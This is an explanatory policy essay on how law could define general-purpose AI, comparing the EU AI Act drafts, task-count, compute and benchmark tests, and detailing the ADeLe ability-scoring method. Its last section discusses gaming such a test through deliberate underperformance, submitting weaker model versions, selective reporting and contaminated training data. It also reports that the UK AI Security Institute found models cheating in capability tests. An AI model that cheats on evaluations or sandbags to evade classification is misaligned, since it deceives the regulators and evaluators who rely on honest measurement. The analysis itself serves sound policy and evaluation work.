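# How to Define General-Purpose AI in Law: Benchmark Tests, Declared Task Counts and Compute Thresholds

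## Why does the law need a test for general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI (GPAI) can do many different tasks, whereas a fixed-purpose system does one identifiable job, such as transcribing speech. A law that places special duties on GPAI needs some way to tell the two apart. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. Its first draft, in 2021, had no category for GPAI, and later drafts added a verbal definition. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche) describes the outcome of the negotiations as a parallel regime based on training-compute thresholds.

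Researchers and regulators have proposed three kinds of test. A system might count as general-purpose if it reaches a minimum score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand school mathematics problems marked right or wrong. It might instead count if its developer says it can do at least a set number of tasks, or if training it took more than a set amount of computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

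Any test a legislature picks will produce two kinds of error. Over-inclusion means covering systems that are not general-purpose, as would happen with a definition loose enough to include linear regression, which fits a straight line through data points. Under-inclusion means missing systems that are general-purpose. For example, a rule written with only chatbots in mind would miss a general-purpose image model.

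The law must also specify whether it is classifying models or systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around one or more models. *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain* (Bertuzzi, 2024) describes ChatGPT as a system and GPT-4 as the model it ran on at the time. According to RTR, the Austrian regulator, a GPAI model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The EU's 2022 drafts referred to GPAI systems, while the final Act deals mainly with GPAI models.

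### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal ranked AI systems by risk, which it judged by their use. The heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" systems. These were either part of products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices and lifts, or had an intended purpose listed in an annex, such as screening job applications, scoring creditworthiness or examining asylum claims. A system's intended purpose was the use its provider intended, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

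*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this design to EU product safety law, where the same product can face different requirements depending on what it is for. A maker of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics used to reinforce or drain ground, must follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. In the draft AI Act, a system's purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk. For high-risk systems, purpose also determined how much testing was enough, what level of accuracy was appropriate and how long the logs had to be kept.

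Basing duties on a system's intended purpose works well enough for a tool that sorts CVs, since the regulator can look up the purpose and see which duties apply. But a large language model has no intended purpose to look up. Boine and Rolnick point out that this was true of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's draft.

Engler and Renda (2022) concluded in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that GPAI developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the draft Act's oversight, although nothing in it exempted them by name. They reasoned that a GPAI model had no intended purpose, so it could not be a high-risk system and its developer owed none of the high-risk duties. If the developer sold the model, the buyer would normally retrain it for a particular job. That retraining probably counted as a "substantial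 modification", which made the buyer the provider in any high-risk use. If the developer instead rented out access over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), the model still met none of the conditions that triggered duties.

The duties then fell on companies that could not carry them out. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a briefing for the Mozilla Foundation (Gahntz and Pershan, 2022), gives a hypothetical example. A company wants short summaries of job applicants' writing samples, so it rents a language model from an AI developer and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on samples from earlier applicants. This is a high-risk use, so the hiring company would have to document the model's data and design, which it has never seen and which may be the developer's trade secrets. The developer could not carry out every duty either, because it does not know how the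 hiring company will use the model and has no access to the fine-tuning data. Gahntz and Pershan want the two companies to share the duties, which requires the law to place duties on developers of models with no specific intended purpose.

Some legal scholars doubt that a GPAI category is the right remedy. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with hiring, and that each use brings its own dangers. These uses share mostly technical properties, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Those properties are easy to define and measure, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for harm and would rather have the law target uses and their effects. A law that covered only the final use would handle the recruitment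 case badly, because the company at the end of the chain cannot supply the required information. But Wang and colleagues also want regulation to cover the whole chain behind a use. It is still disputed whether a model's general properties should be enough to trigger duties before anyone has put it to a particular use.

### What a provider gains by staying outside

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, first made the gap explicit. Engler and Renda recount that under a November 2021 text from the Slovenian presidency, placing GPAI on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. Under its text, the provider of a GPAI system that might become part of a high-risk system had to manage risks, govern its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness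 and cybersecurity. It also had to register the system in an EU database and declare that it conformed to the rules. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. Since nearly any GPAI system could serve some high-risk use, Engler and Renda read these duties as covering practically all GPAI systems from other companies.

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) notes that the Commission's impact assessment had not considered GPAI, so it had not estimated what the GPAI duties would cost. For ordinary high-risk systems, the impact assessment had estimated that a firm of 50 people with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and take a single product through the conformity assessment. The duties for GPAI differed, so this range gives only a rough sense of scale.

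A provider could avoid such costs by changing what it sold. Engler and Renda noted that the May 2022 text might discourage companies from selling GPAI models when a task-specific model would escape the burden, and they could not tell how much a company would have to change a general model's appearance or function before it counted as task-specific. The text also exempted any provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people would misuse the system. Gahntz and Pershan objected that this let the original providers shield themselves from responsibility with a few lines of documentation. A definition of GPAI therefore has to work even when companies know what it says and have a reason to fall outside it.

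### The start-up survey of 2022

Some companies could not tell whether their systems counted as general-purpose AI. From mid-October to mid-November 2022, appliedAI, a German initiative for the application of AI, surveyed 113 start-ups and other firms that develop AI in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The survey quoted a definition of general-purpose AI and asked whether the company's own system met it. Of the 112 companies that answered this question, 45 per cent (about 50) said yes. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) reports that another 13 per cent (about 15) were not sure.

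The survey does not establish that nearly half of Europe's AI start-ups were building general-purpose AI, because the companies classified themselves and only 65 per cent had looked into the AI Act beforehand. appliedAI acknowledges that it did not control for respondents' knowledge of the Act and that it reached only some of Europe's AI start-ups. The counts it cites range from about 500 start-ups in three countries to 1,600 across Europe. Recruiting through industry associations may also have drawn in firms with a grievance, and appliedAI argues for lighter rules in its report.

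The questionnaire's definition covered any system "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, pattern detection and translation. By October 2022 the Council's draft had changed this to functions that the provider *intends* the system to perform. The 45 per cent figure is therefore based on an earlier definition than the one the Council adopted that December, and the newer wording might have produced a different result.

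The survey is good evidence for the narrower claim that the definition could lead companies to classify single-purpose products as general-purpose AI. Its respondents included companies that sell one technique, such as video analysis or anomaly detection, to any customer. Such a company could read "image recognition" and "pattern detection" in the definition and honestly answer yes, although its product does only one thing. Many of these companies would have been small enough for the exemption in the May 2022 text, but their customers and investors still had to know what they were buying. A manager at AI Sweden, one of the partner associations, told appliedAI that the mere risk of a general-purpose label creates the kind of uncertainty venture capitalists avoid.

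### What the rival definitions count

Uuk and colleagues thought the Council's wording might be broad enough to cover linear regression. They collected alternatives that researchers and advocacy groups had proposed in 2022 and 2023. Most of these seem similar, but they differ in which products they cover. One product on which they differ is the ready-made object-detection model that cloud companies rent out, which finds and labels the objects in a picture. Its customers may be supermarkets, farms or police forces.

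*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) defines a GPAI system as one that can do a range of distinct tasks, either as it stands or after some adaptation, including at least a few that nobody deliberately trained it to do. The object detector doesn't qualify because it does a single task, though in many places. The same researchers' commentary on the proposal, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, also distinguishes real generality from bundling. A phone assistant made up of a speech recogniser, a translator and a calendar tool does several tasks, but it is still a fixed-purpose system if each part does only the job its makers trained it to do. The clause about training is the definition's weak point, because a developer that deliberately trains its model on every task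 it advertises could argue that none of the model's abilities was unintended, and the evidence is in the developer's own records.

Gahntz and Pershan define GPAI as systems that providers supply without a specific intended purpose and that can then serve many purposes, including ones the provider never foresaw or declared. They cite object-detection models from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as products that often come without a specified purpose, so their definition probably covers the detector. The definition closely matches the gap in the 2021 draft, but it also leaves much of the classification to the provider, who writes the documentation that may or may not state a purpose.

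Engler and Renda define GPAI models by how they are made as well as by what they do. The models are trained on especially large datasets, with relatively large amounts of computation, to perform many distinct tasks, which makes them easy to adapt to more specific ones. Engler and Renda also give the clearest explanation of what makes two tasks distinct. Completing a sentence and summarising a text are distinct tasks because the responses take different forms, whereas matching a face to a database is one task whether a police force or a shop does it. By the same reasoning, the object detector is not a GPAI model. The reference to large datasets accurately describes the models of 2022, but it would exclude equally versatile models if developers learned to train them on less data.

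Campos and Laurent (2023), whose definition Uuk and colleagues reprint, stay close to Gutierrez and colleagues but require a range of distinct *valuable* tasks and drop the words about adaptation. Requiring valuable tasks would exclude a system that does many trivial things, but someone would have to decide which tasks are valuable. Dropping adaptation could exclude a model that needs fine-tuning before it can do anything new. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, went further and proposed numerical thresholds, one for test scores and one for tasks.

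Nearly all these proposals depend on the idea of a "distinct task", but there is no agreed list of tasks or agreed level of detail for defining them. The Act as adopted has the same problem because it also refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks".

Some wanted to keep the category broad. Myers West, Hanna and colleagues, in *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a brief with more than 50 further signatories, argued that GPAI is an expansive category, that the law must cover a spectrum of technologies if it is to last, and that the Council's definition was a good model. They regarded what critics called over-inclusion as a way to cover the next kind of system. How much over-inclusion is tolerable depends partly on the duties that come with the label. A short documentation duty does little harm to a company that didn't need to be covered, but the full set of high-risk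 duties could put a small company out of business.

### Four approaches and four criteria

Uuk and colleagues ask what a regulator would have to measure and name three criteria for a good measure. A test should be practical, meaning it is straightforward to apply, reduces uncertainty and is not overly burdensome. It should be flexible enough to cover language, vision, speech, robotics and other fields. It should also be future-proof, meaning it anticipates changes in the technology or can at least catch up with them.

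They warn in their conclusion that companies could "game" the rules by deliberately missing a threshold, but their criteria do not include resistance to this. It should be the fourth criterion, because providers benefit from escaping classification. A test resists circumvention if a developer cannot change the result without changing what its system can do.

The simplest of the approaches examined is quantity, the number of distinct tasks a system can perform. Counting is easy once a list of tasks exists, and a list can cover every field. But the EU has no official list, and specialists would have to keep adding to one as new products create new tasks. Developers could also stay under a fixed number to avoid having their systems classed as general-purpose.

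Counting tasks alone would include too many systems, because even a crude autocomplete program could in principle write the rest of a complex report, though badly. The next approach is therefore to measure how well a system performs its tasks. Benchmarks for text, audio and video already exist, which helps with flexibility, but many go unused and some give misleading results. Regulators would still have to agree on what counts as a satisfactory result, and Uuk and colleagues caution that developers may misrepresent what their systems can do.

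Adaptability is the ease with which a system takes on a new task. A face-recognition system is useless without a picture of a face. A general-purpose system can often pick up a new task from a few examples or a description alone, whether it is a language model or a system that handles images or controls robots. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. The game presented the model as a storyteller, but players found prompts that let them use its other abilities. A test of adaptability might expose a general model that its developer sells under a narrow label, which a declared purpose or task count would not do. The test does worse on practicality, since a regulator must decide which new tasks to try and how many examples to allow. Some systems without a fixed purpose also do not adapt in this way.

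The remaining approach, emergence, concerns abilities that smaller models lack and that appear as models grow. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may manage tasks that a model of the same design trained with 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the computation, cannot do at all. Uuk and colleagues discuss computation only here, as one of several things that grow with ability, and do not propose it as a separate test. They rate emergence as good evidence of generality when someone observes it and as weak evidence when nobody does. Regulators cannot always identify systems with emergent abilities in advance, and most of the known cases in 2023 came from language models. The approach also gives developers a reason not to look for new abilities, because those that nobody has looked for go unreported.

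Uuk and colleagues recommend using the four together, so that a system counts as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of them. This would make the law harder to avoid, because a developer would have to keep a system below every threshold. It would also make the law more likely to cover narrow systems by mistake, since one badly set threshold is enough to include them.

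## How would a benchmark-based definition work?

Uuk and colleagues quote Nicolas Moës's preferred definition from 2022, under which general-purpose AI systems are those that "score above x% on the EU standardised testing suite for generality". A European Benchmarking Institute would administer the suite, but neither the suite nor the institute existed. The appeal is that a system's legal status would depend on its score, so nobody would have to argue about what the system is for.

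Moës does not say what the suite would contain, and the choice of items can decide the result. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on an evaluation method described below, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another, because the tests demand very different things. The language of the tests also matters, since a model that does well in English may struggle in some of the EU's 23 other official languages. Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game* reports that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wants benchmarks to reflect linguistic and cultural diversity.

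The pass mark is missing as well, since x is only a placeholder. Someone would have to found and staff the institute, and decide whether it tests every system itself or accepts results from developers. The law would also have to specify which version of a system to test, because developers update their models often, and a model that can use a calculator or search the web will get more answers right than the same model on its own.

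### From tasks to abilities

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill these gaps. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, which had assembled 15 outside experts to advise on the AI Act's chapter on GPAI models. It is advice and does not state the Commission's position. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), in the same series, covers the Act's upper tier, models with systemic risk.

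Under the Act, a GPAI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Burden and colleagues make this measurable by assessing abilities instead of tasks. Summarising a contract, a novel and a police report may count as one task or three, but it requires reading comprehension either way. They reason that a model competent in several abilities that many tasks share can do a wide range of tasks. A regulator would then need a list of abilities instead of an official list of tasks.

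Their list comes from research on human intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies many intelligence tests, puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, ten broad abilities beneath it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. In 2021 Tolan and colleagues built on the theory to produce 14 abilities relevant to AI:

- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
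- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and sequential decision-making
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling, or working out what others think and want
- metacognition, or judging what one does and does not know

Burden and colleagues keep four of the 14 abilities so that developers don't have to test them all. Attention and search means finding relevant information in a stream of data. Comprehension and expression covers understanding text or other material and putting ideas into words, images or sound. Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction means generalising from examples and learning from instructions. Quantitative and logical reasoning covers working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

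They accept that a different selection of domains may be defensible. Leaving out sensorimotor interaction is easy to justify, since a model can do a great deal without a body. It is harder to justify leaving out planning now that many models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. The four domains also exclude factual knowledge, and this affects which models rank highest.

### Rating how demanding each item is

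Burden and colleagues reject average accuracy as a measure of competence, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess will be right. They recommend ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Burden and all three co-authors helped to develop ADeLe, so their recommendation is not independent.

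Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks and rated each one on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and has a written description and three sample items for every level. A puzzle about what follows from four premises, including "all A are B" and "some B are C", might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to primary school and level 5 to graduate study.

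This adds up to nearly 290,000 ratings, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce them. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale by hand, with three people rating each item, and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o agreed with them closely, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good. People who know the scales well would therefore mostly give the same ratings, though an expert working for a company that disputes its classification might not.

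The legal test would also depend on products of the companies it regulates. GPT-4o rates the items, and it grades the models' answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grading seems accurate, since Zhou and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct.

Once the items have ratings, the model answers all of them. To find its ability in logical reasoning, for example, the evaluator takes the levels one at a time. At level 3, the evaluator keeps only the items that rate 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other scale, so that a hard piece of chemistry does not distort the result. The evaluator works out what share of these items the model got right, does the same at the other levels, and fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

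P(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here P(l) is the chance of success on an item at level l, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability score. When l equals a, the chance of success is exactly one half. A model with a score of 4 therefore gets about half of the level-4 items right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. (Zhou and colleagues actually calculate the score as the area under the curve, which gives almost the same number for any model that gets nearly all the easiest items right.)

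Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science by this method, and its plain accuracy on the same items was 62 per cent. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower accuracy to below 40 per cent. The ability score would stay at 4.3, because the share of right answers at each level would not change. The effect of the item mix on accuracy is a serious problem for a definition like Moës's, where x is a percentage, because whoever assembles the suite can move the result by adding easy or hard items. With ability scores, a regulator could replace old items without resetting the pass mark.

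A legal test must also reflect what a model can do outside the test. To examine this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's ratings. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, which would happen half the time by guessing. The predictors averaged 84 per cent on familiar kinds of item, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on entirely new benchmarks.

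Burden and colleagues describe the predictions as "routinely" 85 per cent accurate or higher, but only five of the 15 models reached that level even on familiar items. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88 per cent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, the two most predictable models in the experiment. The ability scores also help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, but less reliably the more those tasks differ from the test.

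### Comparing the model with people

An ability score of 4 means little to a legislator unless it is tied to something outside the test, so Burden and colleagues propose basing the levels on human performance. An item would be at level 1 if about one person in ten could answer it, at level 3 if about one in 1,000 could, and so on.

They prefer this to a comparison with the average person because an average doesn't show how much people's scores vary. Suppose people average 50 per cent on a test and a model scores 37.5 per cent, three-quarters of the human average. The model is worse than practically everybody if everyone scores close to 50, but it beats more than a third of people if their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

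The lower levels are fairly cheap to check. A few hundred items per domain would do, with dozens of people answering each one on an online research platform. The upper levels are impractical to test this way, because an item that one person in 100,000 can solve would need about 100,000 participants to produce a single right answer. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the middle levels or recruiting experts for the hardest items. The regulator would also have to decide which people to compare models with. Graduates would find many items easier than a cross-section of adults would, so this choice would in effect raise or lower the pass mark.

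Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at this comparison in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They took published human results from reasoning tests and international school tests such as PISA, a test for 15-year-olds, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on the same questions.

Romero and colleagues found that a step up the scale means different things in different domains. Each step is meant to divide the number of people who succeed by ten. They estimated that it divides the number by about 17 for attention, but by about 1 for comprehension and expression, where people found the higher-rated items hardly any harder. Three steps would therefore divide the number by nearly 5,000 on the attention scale and barely change it on the comprehension scale. Both domains are among the four that Burden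 and colleagues chose, so an average of the domain scores mixes unlike units.

The language models' estimates are not yet good enough to correct the scales for legal use. To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models one subgroup's results, such as those of younger participants, and asked for the full sample's results, which the researchers already knew. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on a set of reasoning questions, and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the estimates also correlated less strongly with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83).

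### Running the test

The evaluator first decides exactly what to test, including any tools the models may use. Every model must have the same tools, and Burden and colleagues leave the choice of tools to policymakers.

The next step excludes any model that cannot take instructions as text, speech or worked examples. This would rule out an object detector or a linear regression before any testing. The regulator would then test each remaining model in a form it was built for, such as text or audio, and a model that handles several forms would need to be competent in only one. For now a regulator could do this only for text, because ADeLe has no test items for images, sound or robotics.

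The models work without human help and under fixed settings. The evaluator rewords some items to check that the results do not depend on phrasing. Burden and colleagues also want access to the items restricted, to stop models from being trained on them or failing them on purpose.

### Turning four scores into one

The evaluator now has a score for each domain and must combine them. Take a hypothetical model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average:

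- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.73.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4) = 0.62.
- The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the reciprocals: 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.2) = 0.48.

With a pass mark of 0.65, the model is general-purpose under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric or harmonic mean.

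The averages differ in how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A model that scores 0.9 in three domains would pass under the arithmetic mean even if it scored zero in the fourth, but it would need at least 0.25 there under the geometric mean and 0.36 under the harmonic mean. The choice depends on what the law means by generality. A model that reads and writes well but cannot handle numbers is still useful for many jobs, which favours the arithmetic mean. A legislator who thinks a general-purpose model should have no such gap would prefer the harmonic mean.

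Burden and colleagues also consider setting a pass mark for each domain and counting the passes. They suggest requiring three out of four as one possible rule, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. The hypothetical model would qualify under that rule but not under one that required all four.

ADeLe has two scales for comprehension and expression and two for quantitative and logical reasoning. These two domains will count double unless the evaluator first merges each pair of scales into a single score.

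### Results for 15 language models

Burden and colleagues applied the averages to the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The scores below are on the ADeLe scale and are not adjusted for human performance. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
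|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | not given | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | not given | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
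| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not given | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Davinci-002 | 175 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Babbage-002 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The choice of average makes almost no difference here. Burden and colleagues tried pass marks from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and no model passed under one average but failed under another at any of these marks. These models have fairly even abilities, unlike the hypothetical model with its single weak domain.

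The pass mark matters much more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, o1, at 4.5. Burden and colleagues write that 4.0 seems to match what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, so it would narrowly fail. When they counted the domains each model passed instead of averaging its scores, requiring one domain more or fewer could also change the status of several models.

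Larger models score higher within each family, though with diminishing returns. Llama scores rise from 1.61 at 1 billion parameters to 3.73 at 405 billion, but only 0.10 of that gain comes from the increase from 90 billion to 405 billion. Burden and colleagues also plot ability against estimated training compute and report a general correlation, without giving a coefficient.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to scores. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the answers of a much larger reasoning model (a technique called distillation), scores almost as high as a Llama model nearly 60 times its size. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step raises its reasoning scores, so leaving out knowledge probably helps the DeepSeek model.

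The exercise ranks 15 language models by strength. None of them is a fixed-purpose system, so the exercise does not show that the method can tell general-purpose AI from fixed-purpose AI. A low score may mean that a model is weak at everything rather than narrow. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, scores 2.30. It would fail at any pass mark between 3 and 4, the range Burden and colleagues assumed to limit the number of models covered. Yet Uuk and colleagues gave ChatGPT as an example of general-purpose AI in 2023.

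Burden and colleagues leave the pass mark to the competent authority and recommend regular reviews as models improve. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab examined scores for 21 models and found that at least one had passed level 5 in every area the scales cover. ADeLe has no items above level 5, so the highest scores are unreliable. This is a minor problem for a legal test with a pass mark of 3 or 4, because such a test mainly needs good items around that level.

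Legislators need not raise the required score just because models improve. If the score represents the minimum ability that makes a model general-purpose, it can stay the same as more models exceed it. They would have to raise it only if they wanted to keep the number of regulated models small.

### The case for testing abilities

A benchmark test has the advantage of directly measuring the abilities that the legal definition is based on. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, ties the definition to a model's functional characteristics. A test of abilities applies regardless of a model's architecture or training method. It would cover a small distilled model that performs as well as a large one, and it would still work if developers learned to train equally capable models with far less computation.

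The evaluator also needs nothing from the developer except access to the model, so Zhou and colleagues could score GPT-4o and o1 without knowing their size. Because an ADeLe score depends only on a model's own answers, a competitor's new release cannot change the model's legal status. A rule that covered, for example, the ten most capable models would not give developers that certainty.

### What it would cost a small developer

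According to Zhou and colleagues, running a model on all 16,108 items takes from a few GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) for a small model to hundreds or thousands for a large one. Their shorter version, ADeLe-Light, has 6,179 items and needs about a third of the GPU-hours, with a slight loss of precision, but they recommend the full set for final results. Rating the items and comparing them with human performance are separate expenses, which a public body could pay once on behalf of everyone.

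The computing cost of testing depends on the size of the model, not the company. A start-up that builds a small model would pay little, but one that adapts a very large open model and has to test its version separately would pay about as much for testing as the company that built the original.

A small developer would have to pay for computing time, prepare its model for testing, perhaps pay an independent evaluator, and repeat the process for every version that the law treats as new. Computing time may not be the main expense. If the model works with images or speech, someone would first have to create suitable test items.

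Some developers would have to test their models only to prove that the law does not apply to them. Excluding models that cannot take instructions would spare most makers of fixed-purpose systems from testing. A regulator could also use the short version as a first check and require the full test only for models that score close to the pass mark. Another study for the Joint Research Centre recommends a similar approach to safety testing, with the most expensive evaluations only for models that exceed a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

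## How can a benchmark-based definition be gamed, and where does it fail?

High scores on public leaderboards attract customers and investors, but a benchmark-based legal definition gives a developer that wants to stay outside the GPAI rules a reason to score low. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn that companies may deliberately score below a threshold.

A developer has an incentive to score well for customers and poorly for the regulator, but advertising excellent results while submitting poor ones gives the regulator an obvious reason to investigate. The temptation to submit low scores is greatest for companies that publish no scores, and for those with models just above the threshold, where a small drop changes the legal result but customers would hardly notice.

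*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can optimise a system for a metric at the expense of the requirement behind it. It observes that the AI Act assumes every requirement has some metric that measures it accurately. The paper is about requirements such as fairness and robustness, but a benchmark-based definition makes the same assumption about generality, and some developers would want the measurement to be inaccurate.

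### Inflated scores

Most research on benchmark cheating concerns scores that are too high. One cause is that test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so the model can answer from memory. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI confirmed that it had trained the model on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI used the benchmarks' practice problems, not the test items, but practice on the same kind of problem can still raise a score more than it improves the model's general mathematical ability.

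Developers can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few large companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In simulations, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the score, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of contests.

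Access to the Arena's data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

A high benchmark score can mislead even when the developer has done nothing wrong, because the model itself may cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found models cheating in its capability tests.

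Inflated scores are a smaller problem for a legal definition than for a leaderboard, because few developers would cheat to score high enough to be regulated. But scores can also be inflated by accident. Popular benchmarks circulate on the web, so a small company that trains on web text may produce a model that has memorised enough answers to pass. The law would then treat a weak model as general-purpose.

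The standard defence against gaming is to keep test items secret and replace them often. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) gives the example of AILuminate, a set of safety tests that mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. Replacing items costs money because people have to write and rate the new ones. Secrecy also creates a legal problem, because a company that disputes its classification will want to see the questions. Burden and colleagues want access to the items restricted, but they also ask for public datasets and code so that others can repeat the test. A regulator could partly reconcile these aims by publishing items after retiring them.

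Keeping the test questions secret helps much less against deliberate failure. It stops a developer from training a model to fail particular questions, but the developer can still weaken the model overall, and it will then fail the secret questions too.

### Submitting a weaker version

The simplest way for a developer to fail a benchmark deliberately is to give the evaluator a weaker version than the one customers will use. It might be an earlier version from the same training run, or the same model with less time to reason. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the Arena's leaderboard was the one available to the public. The Verge reported in April 2025 that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it had released. Meta had chosen a version that users would like, but a developer could similarly submit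 one that scores badly.

A developer near the pass mark might not even have to weaken its model, because it could use selective submission in reverse and submit its lowest-scoring version. Suppose the scores of a model's versions vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the ADeLe scale. The lowest of ten versions would score about 0.15 below the average. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 4.13 across its four domains, so the lowest of ten such versions would score about 3.98 and fall below a pass mark of 4.0.

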